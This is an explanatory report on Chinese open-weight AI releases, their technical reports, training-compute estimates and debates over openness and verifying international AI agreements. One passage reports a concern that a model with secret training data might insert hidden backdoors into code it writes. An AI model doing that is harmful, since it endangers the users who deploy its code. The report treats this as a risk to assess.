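# What Chinese Open-Weight Models and Technical Reports Reveal About Chinese AI Capability

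## What a Chinese model release contains and who publishes them

Several Chinese companies put their large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, online for anyone to download. Many of these releases include a paper explaining how the company built the model. The leading American developers mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the model files, so outsiders can examine some Chinese systems more closely than American ones. Researchers and governments use the Chinese releases to judge how capable Chinese AI is and how companies build it, but how well the releases support these judgements depends first on what they contain.

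DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a preview version of DeepSeek V4 on 24 April 2026. It published the usual weights, model card, technical report and licence. It did not release the training data or training code, or disclose how much of the training ran on which chips.

### The parts of the V4 release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. Training sets these numbers, and their final values are called weights. DeepSeek published the weights for two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the models without DeepSeek's permission, train them further, or test them themselves. V4-Pro is far too large to fit in a home computer's memory. DeepSeek lists its base version on Hugging Face, a site where developers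 share models, in a format that mostly takes one byte per parameter, so the files come to roughly 1.6 terabytes.

The files are checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at a particular point in training. Developers first pre-train a model by having it learn to predict what comes next in an enormous body of general text. DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Developers then post-train the base model on worked examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet some standard, until it behaves like an assistant and can use tools. According to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek put both a base checkpoint and a post-trained one online for each of the two V4 models. Outsiders can compare the two checkpoints or post-train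 the base model themselves.

V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, like most of the large Chinese models of the past two years. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any one token, whereas an ordinary network uses all its parameters for every token. V4-Pro has 61 layers, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each layer has 384 experts, six of which process a given token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Developers therefore state two sizes for these models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion total parameters, which determine how much memory it needs, and 49 billion active parameters, about 3 per cent of the total, which largely determine how much arithmetic it does per token.

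The report gives enough detail for a reader to check these figures. Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or about 66 million parameters. With 385 experts in each of 61 layers, the experts total about 1.55 trillion parameters, nearly the whole model. Each token uses seven experts per layer, or about 28 billion parameters across all the layers. The attention mechanism and other shared parts must account for the rest of the 49 billion used per token.

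A model card is much less detailed than a technical report. DeepSeek's (2026) eight-page card for V4 gives the release date, sizes, intended uses, licence and a general statement about data. The page on Hugging Face adds benchmark scores and instructions for running the model. The technical report is more than fifty pages long and covers the architecture, the software that spreads the work over many chips, the training settings and the test results. It also describes some of the problems DeepSeek had, including sudden jumps in the model's error during training. DeepSeek found two remedies for these jumps but concedes that it does not fully understand why they work.

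Nobody outside the company normally reviews such a report before it appears. The card and the report disagree slightly on the size of V4-Flash, by a billion parameters. DeepSeek's report on R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous, did go through a journal and was published in *Nature* in 2025. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) cites it along with reports on four other DeepSeek models.

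Most of what DeepSeek left out is material another laboratory would need to repeat the work. The report lists categories of training data, such as mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and the model card divides the pre-training data into public internet data and data licensed from third parties. The report names no datasets or licensors, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* pointed out. The code on Hugging Face is for running the model. DeepSeek also published a program that makes the model's experts run faster on Nvidia chips, but not the full system it used to train V4. It is unknown how DeepSeek divided the training between Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026).

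Because of these gaps, V4 is better described as an open-weight model, although companies and newspapers often write "open-source". Open-source software comes with source code from which any programmer can rebuild the program. Weights are the product of training, so they are more like the finished program than its source code, and no one could rebuild V4 from what DeepSeek published. DeepSeek did release the weights and accompanying code under a standard open-source licence, the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the material provided they keep the copyright notice. Some other Chinese developers attach further conditions.

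### The main developers

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek sells access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to them. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal's Tracy Qu, in *China's DeepSeek Launches Long-Awaited AI Model*, reported that DeepSeek was seeking at least $300 million in its first outside fundraising. The company has published weights and a report for each of its major models since V3. It replaces models on its own service quickly, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep studying the older ones. In September, for example, DeepSeek (2026) announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to a newer model, V4.1-Flash, from the 14th of that month.

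Qwen is the model family of Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that offers the models through its cloud business. It is the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Alibaba publishes the weights of many small and medium-sized versions. The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5* describes one with 397 billion parameters, and its *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reports that smaller versions followed under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed, including the two covered in The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date* and Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*.

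Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* cites Bloomberg as reporting that the company was valued at about $50 billion in October 2026 and planned to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. Moonshot tends to open its API first and publish the weights later. It announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported, released the weights and a technical report afterwards. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, reached API customers on 23 October and became downloadable on 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as K3 with more reinforcement learning.

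Moonshot's licences have also grown stricter. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, had one unusual condition, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*. The licence for K3.1 Pro keeps that rule and adds another. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Anyone can still download and test K3.1 Pro, but it is further from open source than V4.

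Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the world's first large language model developer to go public. Its annual recurring revenue reached $1 billion that July, according to Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model*. It released GLM-5.2, one of its GLM models, under the MIT License, according to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*. Z.ai sometimes tests a model publicly under another name before identifying it as its own. GLM-5.3-Flash, for example, first circulated as Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). When Z.ai opened GLM-5.4 to all subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026, it delayed the API until after a safety assessment and said only that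 it planned to publish the weights, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, is the large exception because it keeps its main models closed. Quartz counts it among the rivals that reduced DeepSeek's early lead in the Chinese market. Estimates of Chinese capability based on published weights therefore leave out one of the country's biggest developers, whose best models could be better or worse than the ones outsiders can test.

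### Releases from December 2024 to November 2026

DeepSeek's parameter counts come from its own documents, and those for the other companies come from press accounts of their announcements. A dash marks a detail missing from those accounts. B stands for billion and T for trillion.

| Model | Date | Total / active parameters | Weights released | Technical report | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
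| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671B / 37B | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek, The Decoder |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671B / 37B | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek, The Decoder |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | over 1T / — | No | — | The Decoder |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1T / 32B | Yes | — | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671B / 37B | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | Yes | — | The Decoder |
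| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 754B / — | Yes | — | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | Yes | Yes | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 284B / 13B | Yes | Yes | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | about 700B / — | Yes | — | The Decoder, Business Standard |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | — | Yes | Yes | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | about 700B / — | Promised within two weeks | — | Business Standard |
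| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | — | Yes | — | TechNode |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552B + 196B / 8B or 16B | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Yes, in November | — | TechNode |
| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | 2.4T / 71B | No | — | Mint |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | — | Planned | — | Yicai |

V3, R1 and V3.2 share one size because DeepSeek built all three on the same design. The Decoder gives that design 685 billion parameters, including an extra module for predicting several tokens at once. V4.1-Flash has four numbers because it departs from the usual scheme. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lists a main network of 552 billion parameters and a separate memory of 196 billion, of which the model uses only a small part at a time. The model also uses 8 billion parameters per token to process input and 16 billion to generate output.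 A single figure for "active parameters" therefore doesn't describe the model well, which matters when estimating costs from it.

A company may have written a report even where the report column shows a dash, because developers often write one report for a family of models, as Alibaba did for Qwen3 in May 2025 and Moonshot did for Kimi K2 that July. Still, DeepSeek is the only one of the four companies with a report listed for every entry. Much of what outsiders believe about how Chinese laboratories work therefore comes from DeepSeek, which may not be typical.

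From V3 to K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the table grew about fourfold in total parameters and nearly threefold in active parameters.

### Why governments read the releases

Model releases are among the few public sources of technical detail for a government that wants to know whether limits on chip sales are slowing Chinese developers, or whether a Chinese model could help someone attack its networks. Company announcements give prices and favourable test scores. A technical report can give the number of layers and the amount of training text, and a government's specialists can use the weights to test the model themselves. The Decoder reported that a British institute tested Kimi K3 and found its hacking abilities far behind those of the leading models.

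Chinese model releases have also become useful in diplomacy. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and hold what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". American officials preparing for such talks need an estimate of Chinese capability that does not depend on what their counterparts tell them, and they can get part of that estimate by downloading and testing Chinese models.

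## Three views of how much the releases reveal

People who study the Chinese releases disagree about how much of that estimate the releases can supply. Some treat them as good evidence, because anyone can run the weights and read about the methods. Others argue that companies with products to sell choose what to publish, and that they leave out most of their spending and any models they keep private. Another objection is that the companies publish voluntarily, so a government that relied on their releases to check compliance with an agreement could lose its evidence at any time.

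### Openness as evidence

Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and now an academic at Tsinghua University, defended openness on a panel in Paris in February 2025. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* quotes her as arguing that open-source development gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems". She said it made people nervous that most of the large American companies do not share the technology behind their products. The university's own account, Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, reports that she called the "complete opacity" of some companies' models the greater concern.

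Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led an international report on AI safety, told the same panel that open models leave the technology exposed to criminals, but he accepted that it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. His concession carries more weight than Fu's argument, because she was defending her own country's industry. They disagreed about whether openness is dangerous, but both thought outsiders learn more from an open model. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) similarly argues that openness makes misuse easier but also provides transparency that is "something rare in international AI governance".

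Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper for *Nature*. Unless developers share much of their process publicly, he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, "it becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks". In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek clarified technical details, including the kinds of data it had trained on. The company was willing to disclose more when asked, but the first version of the paper, which most people read, was less detailed.

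The argument is strongest on methods. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Ngor Luong (2026) writes that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, openly published details of their models. American companies, by contrast, have strong incentives to treat their training know-how, infrastructure design and data as trade secrets. Luong also credits Chinese laboratories with advances in architecture and training that are now standard in the industry. Wide adoption is a kind of test, because an engineer who uses a published method soon finds out whether it works.

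Even SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm and one of DeepSeek's sharper critics, predicted in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) that Western laboratories would copy any improvement DeepSeek published "almost immediately". It singled out multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek had introduced in May 2024. A language model stores a growing amount of data about a conversation as it continues. By the firm's account, DeepSeek's technique shrinks this store by about 93 per cent compared with standard attention, which makes the model cheaper to run. Other laboratories can check the saving without having to trust DeepSeek, by building the same mechanism and measuring its memory use.

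Users can also check the companies' claims. By March 2026 developers had put more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, according to Luong, and each had some chance of noticing if the original performed worse than Alibaba claimed. The companies also have a reason to care about being caught. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a 2025 Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, points out that releasing a model openly helps researchers gain credibility in the global AI community. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) likewise attributes the trust that Chinese companies enjoy to their published weights and architectures.

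The threat of embarrassment deters some false claims more than others. A false parameter count would be obvious to anyone who opened the files, and a model with an inflated coding score would disappoint the programmers who used it. A false figure for the amount of training text is much harder to catch, because users cannot work out the number of training tokens from the weights. The threat also does little to prevent omissions, since a company can leave out any number it would rather not reveal.

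### Openness as selection

The argument that followed R1's release in January 2025 centred on omissions. Many people had concluded from DeepSeek's report on V3, the model R1 was built on, that a Chinese company had matched American ones for less than $6 million. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a direct competitor, responded in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which defended American limits on chip sales to China. He was willing to accept the figure and called some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuine and impressive", but he objected that people were comparing the cost of training one model with the entire budgets of American companies.

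He wrote that developers have many more chips than they use for the models they announce, and that they use the rest for research and "sometimes to train larger models that are not yet ready". According to press reports, which he could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth roughly $1 billion. If the reports were right, DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different from US AI labs".

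Amodei also argued that the low cost of V3 was unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model to any given standard was falling about fourfold each year, and the leading American models were about a year older than V3. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models, and estimated that this accounted for another factor of two in training cost. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as the American models without any break in the trend. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his company's model, had cost "a few $10M's" and declined to be more exact. DeepSeek had given a more precise figure for V3. In a later interview with ChinaTalk, he said that people had been "way overreacting and misunderstanding the implications" of the releases.

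Patel and colleagues were harsher about the cost figure. They compared it to taking one line from a product's bill of materials and calling it the price of the whole product. The figure excluded research and the full cost of owning the hardware. They put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, said in written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had run hundreds of experiments to learn how to carry out the final training run, and that the headline cost did not include them.

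SemiAnalysis also accused DeepSeek of deliberately leaving information out of the original R1 paper. DeepSeek did not disclose how much computing power R1 had needed. SemiAnalysis wrote that this was "not an accident", arguing that the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it had publicly suggested. That may be right, but the evidence for the motive is circumstantial, since it consists of R1 needing a lot of computing power and DeepSeek not saying how much. SemiAnalysis also said that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 was not ahead, which is easier to check because anyone with the weights can run them.

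Training data is a larger gap, and the criticism applies well beyond DeepSeek. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. The group averages imply that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models were closed, averaged about 40. Companies across the index disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how their models are used and with what effect. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

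The Chinese developers scored low despite their reputation for openness, partly because the index covers much more than model weights and architecture. A dozen of its indicators concern how a company acquired its data, for instance, and others cover energy use and the model's economic effects. A developer can publish its weights and fifty pages on architecture and still miss most of these. The researchers also had to collect the information on DeepSeek and Alibaba themselves, as they did for Anthropic, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The low scores are good evidence that the Chinese releases are incomplete, but much weaker evidence that an outsider learns less from DeepSeek than from OpenAI.

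Secrecy about data also limits what anyone can learn from the weights. In the blog post *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Simon Willison discusses Nathan Lambert's observation that many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek models because they come from China. A company that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data away from the developer, but it cannot rule out that the model would insert a backdoor, a hidden weakness, into code it writes. Willison calls the closed training data "the root problem". Lambert works on OLMo, a competing open model, so he has an interest in the point. The same concern would apply equally to an American open-weight model with secret training data.

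*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by an AI governance researcher who wrote a critical commentary on the R1 paper after it appeared in *Nature*, argues that developers should document their data in a standard form and submit to independent audits. Peer review led DeepSeek to provide some extra detail, but a journal's reviewers depend largely on what the company tells them about its data, while an auditor could ask to see the records.

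Finally, companies choose which models to release, and Alibaba and ByteDance keep some of theirs closed. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defence think tank, describes a disagreement over this inside Moonshot. Technicians there said in May 2026 that the research team favoured openness, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models. The newest weights on Hugging Face are therefore not necessarily the best Chinese models, though this doesn't prove that any company is hiding something far better than its published work.

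### Openness that can end

The case against basing an agreement on the releases comes from two groups of writers with mostly different subjects. Analysts of Chinese policy ask whether the releases will continue, while researchers who study arms-control-style agreements ask what evidence one country would need before believing another's promises about AI.

Meinhardt and colleagues, who are generally impressed by the Chinese models, say there is "no guarantee" that the government's support for open releases will last. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says Beijing might restrict them to protect its strategic interests. In July 2026 CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, argued that China would find it harder to reconcile openness with security as its models approached the frontier. In October the government proposed export controls that could cover the weights of some advanced models, according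 to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke then wrote in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing "is making clear that it can" cut off the supply, but was not doing so.

Official support for openness does not guarantee that China will keep releasing model weights. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness", which several newspapers took as support for open models. The Strategist article traces the slogan to 2017 and notes that state media have also used it for data sets, cloud computing and even the design of AI chips. The government could therefore keep using the slogan even if it stopped supporting open models. The article predicts that China will continue to share a wide variety of AI tools but may be less willing to release the weights of an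 unusually powerful model. If so, foreign governments would be unable to examine the weights of the models that concern them most.

The best reply comes from Graham Webster (2026), who writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have speculated since January 2025 that Beijing would force the industry to close, and "the open releases have kept coming". That record is a reason to expect more releases next month. But a negotiator needs an assurance that they will continue even when a company or its government has something to hide, and nineteen months of voluntary publication cannot provide it.

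Research on verification starts from that harder case. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) assumes that one party is actively trying to hide data centres or training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says there is "a substantial risk of defection" because a country might gain a strategic advantage by breaking an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training. Inspectors would track AI chips because the parties do not trust each other.

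Suppose China promised that none of its companies would train a model using more than a fixed amount of computing. A company publishes ten models, and outsiders calculate that all ten are below the limit. They would see the same thing whether the company had kept the promise or had trained an eleventh model above the limit and kept it on its own servers. A published model can show that a company broke the promise if its size and training data put it over the limit, but a company that knew this would have good reason not to publish it. No number of compliant releases can prove compliance, because the promise covers every model the company trains and the company chooses which ones to publish.

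*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a stronger system, which would check developers' declarations of how they used their computing power and would have to confirm claims about what they did *not* do. A technical report resembles such a declaration, except that nobody has authority to check it and it covers only the models a company has chosen to describe. The paper does identify one way publishing weights might help. These declarations are sensitive because they contain the weights and algorithms that are a laboratory's core intellectual property. A Chinese company has already published the weights and many of the algorithms for its open models, so an inspector would have fewer secrets to protect.

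A pledge that DeepSeek has already made raises the same difficulty, though it doesn't involve a limit on computing. In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Among other things, they promised to identify severe threats through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Anyone can red-team the published weights, but the results can't establish whether the company did its own tests before release. If the model readily gives dangerous help, the company may have skipped the tests, or it may have run them and released the model anyway. If the model refuses, it may have learned to do so in ordinary training. Only the company's records or staff could show whether it kept its promise.

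Some agreements need less proof than this. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites the American and Chinese statements that humans should remain in control of nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, but each had its own reasons for the policy and would presumably have followed it anyway. When both governments already want the same restraint, the model releases can be useful background even though they verify nothing. The argument against relying on them applies to promises that one side would benefit from breaking.

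### What an observer can infer

Much of the apparent conflict between these positions disappears because the releases establish a lower bound on Chinese capability but not an upper bound. If testers download a model and it solves a set of new programming problems, its developer evidently has a model that can solve them, however selective it was about what to release. The testers cannot establish an upper bound from the published files because the developer may have a better model that it has not released.

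Let M be the performance that testers measure, R the performance the released model could reach with the best prompts and tools, and C the performance of the best model its developer has. Then

M ≤ R ≤ C.

Better testing brings M closer to R, but nothing in the release shows how far R is from C. For China as a whole, C is the performance of the best model held by any Chinese developer, open or closed.

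Fu Ying and Tunstall's claims about M are well founded, since outsiders can measure it. Amodei's remark about larger models that are not yet ready concerns the gap between R and C, so it is compatible with their claims. The two kinds of selection that critics complain about have opposite effects. Reporting only its best test results makes a company look more capable than it is, while keeping its best model private makes it look less capable. Independent testing corrects the first error but not the second.

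A score in the developer's own report does not establish even a lower bound on capability, because the developer chose the test and the model may have seen the questions in training. Meinhardt and colleagues advise caution with self-reported results partly for this reason. The lower bound also applies only to the model, which may be more capable than anything the laboratory could have built alone. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had trained partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, while Amodei took no position on such reports. If Patel and colleagues were right, V3 would be just as useful to its owner, but it would be weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could do without access to American models.

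The dispute over cost is similar. If DeepSeek's figure for V3 was honest, it set a lower bound on the company's spending, and many readers mistook it for the total. Compute is slightly different because it depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of tokens it trained on. "Model size is verifiable", Amodei noted, but the number of tokens is not. If the company misstated the number of tokens, an outsider's estimate of the training compute can be too high or too low. Even a correct estimate covers only the models the company has described.

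The three positions still lead to different answers on five questions.

People who trust the releases think the published model sizes and token counts are good enough to estimate how much compute a model took to train. Sceptics reply that the unreported experiments and abandoned models matter more for judging whether chip controls work.

The dispute about methods and data is over whether the detailed descriptions of architecture make up for the very little information about data. The answer depends partly on how much of a model's quality comes from data that another laboratory could not obtain.

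The views on capability differ over the size of the gap between released and unreleased models. Released models set a lower bound on Chinese capability, which is close to the true level if the gap is small but could badly mislead a government if companies hold back their strongest models for a year.

Testers can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but they disagree with the companies' critics about how to interpret a report that contains little about safety testing. The company may have done none, or it may have done some without reporting it.

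Webster documents continued releases, while CNAS and Thorbecke warn that they may not last. An analyst assessing this year's Chinese models can largely set this question aside, because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, but a government negotiating a ten-year agreement has to consider it.

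## How much training compute can be calculated from the releases

The published sizes and token counts of DeepSeek's models are enough for a usable estimate of the compute in the main training run. They are much less informative about the company's total computing power, which is what a government considering chip controls most wants to know.

### The rule and what it leaves out

The usual estimate is

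C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens.

In the forward pass, the model processes a token by multiplying each active parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the model's error. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It uses the second result to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six per parameter for each token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used this rule, and researchers have relied on it since.

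The rule counts only arithmetic that involves parameters. It omits the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in attention, which grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, and at that length the model's published dimensions imply that attention adds roughly a seventh to the rule's total. At much greater lengths the rule can be badly wrong. V4-Pro has about a third more active parameters than V3.2, so by the rule it should need about a third more arithmetic per token. But DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent as much as V3.2 when generating with a million tokens of context, because it compresses the earlier text and skips most of it. DeepSeek trained V4 on sequences that grew from 4,000 tokens to a million but did not publish how many tokens it used at each length, so outsiders can't work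 out how much to add for attention.

D also normally leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and then learns from the ones that score well. Both the writing and the training take compute. Generating synthetic data takes compute that D doesn't count either. If the model that writes the text has as many active parameters as the model being trained, writing the text takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, and more if the developer discards most of what was written.

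Finally, the rule assumes that training runs without problems. DeepSeek reported no rollbacks for V3, but with V4 it had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the training. One of its remedies for sudden jumps in error also made training about 20 per cent slower while it was switched on, although DeepSeek used it only when needed and considered the overall effect negligible. The rule also leaves out experiments before the main run. Nearly all these omissions make the estimate too low, so it is best treated as a minimum for the compute the developer used on the model.

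### DeepSeek-V3

V3 is the best case to work through because DeepSeek published a second set of numbers to check the first against. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 3.3 trillion trillion operations.

DeepSeek also reported that pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. Dividing the compute by that time, about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. The H800's theoretical peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training, is about 989 trillion, so DeepSeek would have used about 35 per cent of it.

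That result is plausible. Chips spend much of a large training run waiting for data or for one another, and Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 per cent for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast. V3's figure is only about 17 per cent of the 8-bit peak, so DeepSeek's engineers had room to do better, which makes the claim easier to believe.

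The check can expose an impossible claim. Pre-training would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours even if every chip had run without pause at its 8-bit peak. The reported hours are nearly six times that minimum. If DeepSeek had claimed 300,000 GPU-hours, either that figure or the reported token count would have been false.

It is a much weaker test of the token count. With 10 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion, the same hours would imply 23 per cent of the 16-bit peak, and with 20 trillion they would imply 47 per cent, neither of which is absurd. DeepSeek also wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 chips. Multiplying 180,000 by 14.8 gives exactly 2.664 million, so the company presumably calculated one of these figures from the other, and they don't count as separate evidence.

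Another laboratory could test, without DeepSeek's data, whether a model like this can be trained at 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. It would build the published architecture, train it for a few hours on the same kind of chip and count the tokens processed. The test would not show how many trillion tokens DeepSeek used, or what else the company was running at the time.

### The $5.576 million figure

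DeepSeek turned the GPU-hours into dollars in the introduction to the V3 report.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek used what it called its own cluster, so the total estimates what renting the chips would have cost. At $3 an hour, the total would have been $8.4 million. DeepSeek noted directly below the total that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and trial runs on "architectures, algorithms, or data".

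DeepSeek taught V3 some of its reasoning by distillation from one of its R1-series models. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training could hardly have covered training that teacher model as well, if it needed anything like as much compute as R1.

Many readers missed these qualifications. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still wrote that DeepSeek had trained its January 2025 reasoning model for "only $6 million", which it called pocket change beside what OpenAI or Google spent. The reasoning model was R1, but the figure is for V3. Amodei had already objected to comparing the figure with whole companies' spending. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a closer comparison by setting $5–6 million for V3 against about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI has published no GPU-hours for GPT-4o, so nobody can tell whether the $100 million covers the same costs. The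 paper also applies DeepSeek's figure to an updated V3 from March 2025, although the company had calculated it three months earlier.

In the best-known reply, Patel and colleagues instead estimated DeepSeek's spending on servers, which they put at $1.6 billion. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, shared access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The company had also ordered many more H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. They estimated that operating the machines cost a further $944 million.

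Both figures could be right, because a fleet of 50,000 chips can supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year and V3's official training would have used less than 1 per cent of them. But DeepSeek's figure has better evidence behind it. DeepSeek published the inputs to its estimate and the arithmetic is correct, while Patel and colleagues published no purchase records, so an outsider has to trust their industry contacts.

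### The cost of R1

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, gave no training cost, but the version published in *Nature* that September included one in its supplementary material. DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and for another 80 hours to train R1. Preparing examples for fine-tuning took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total was about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek also acknowledged having A100s, an older Nvidia chip, which it had used for preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

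The $294,000 figure is also easy to misread, because it covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, a base model it already had. Including V3, the total is about 2.9 million GPU-hours and $5.9 million. Reinforcement learning was therefore a small part of R1's cost, though it may be a much larger part for newer models.

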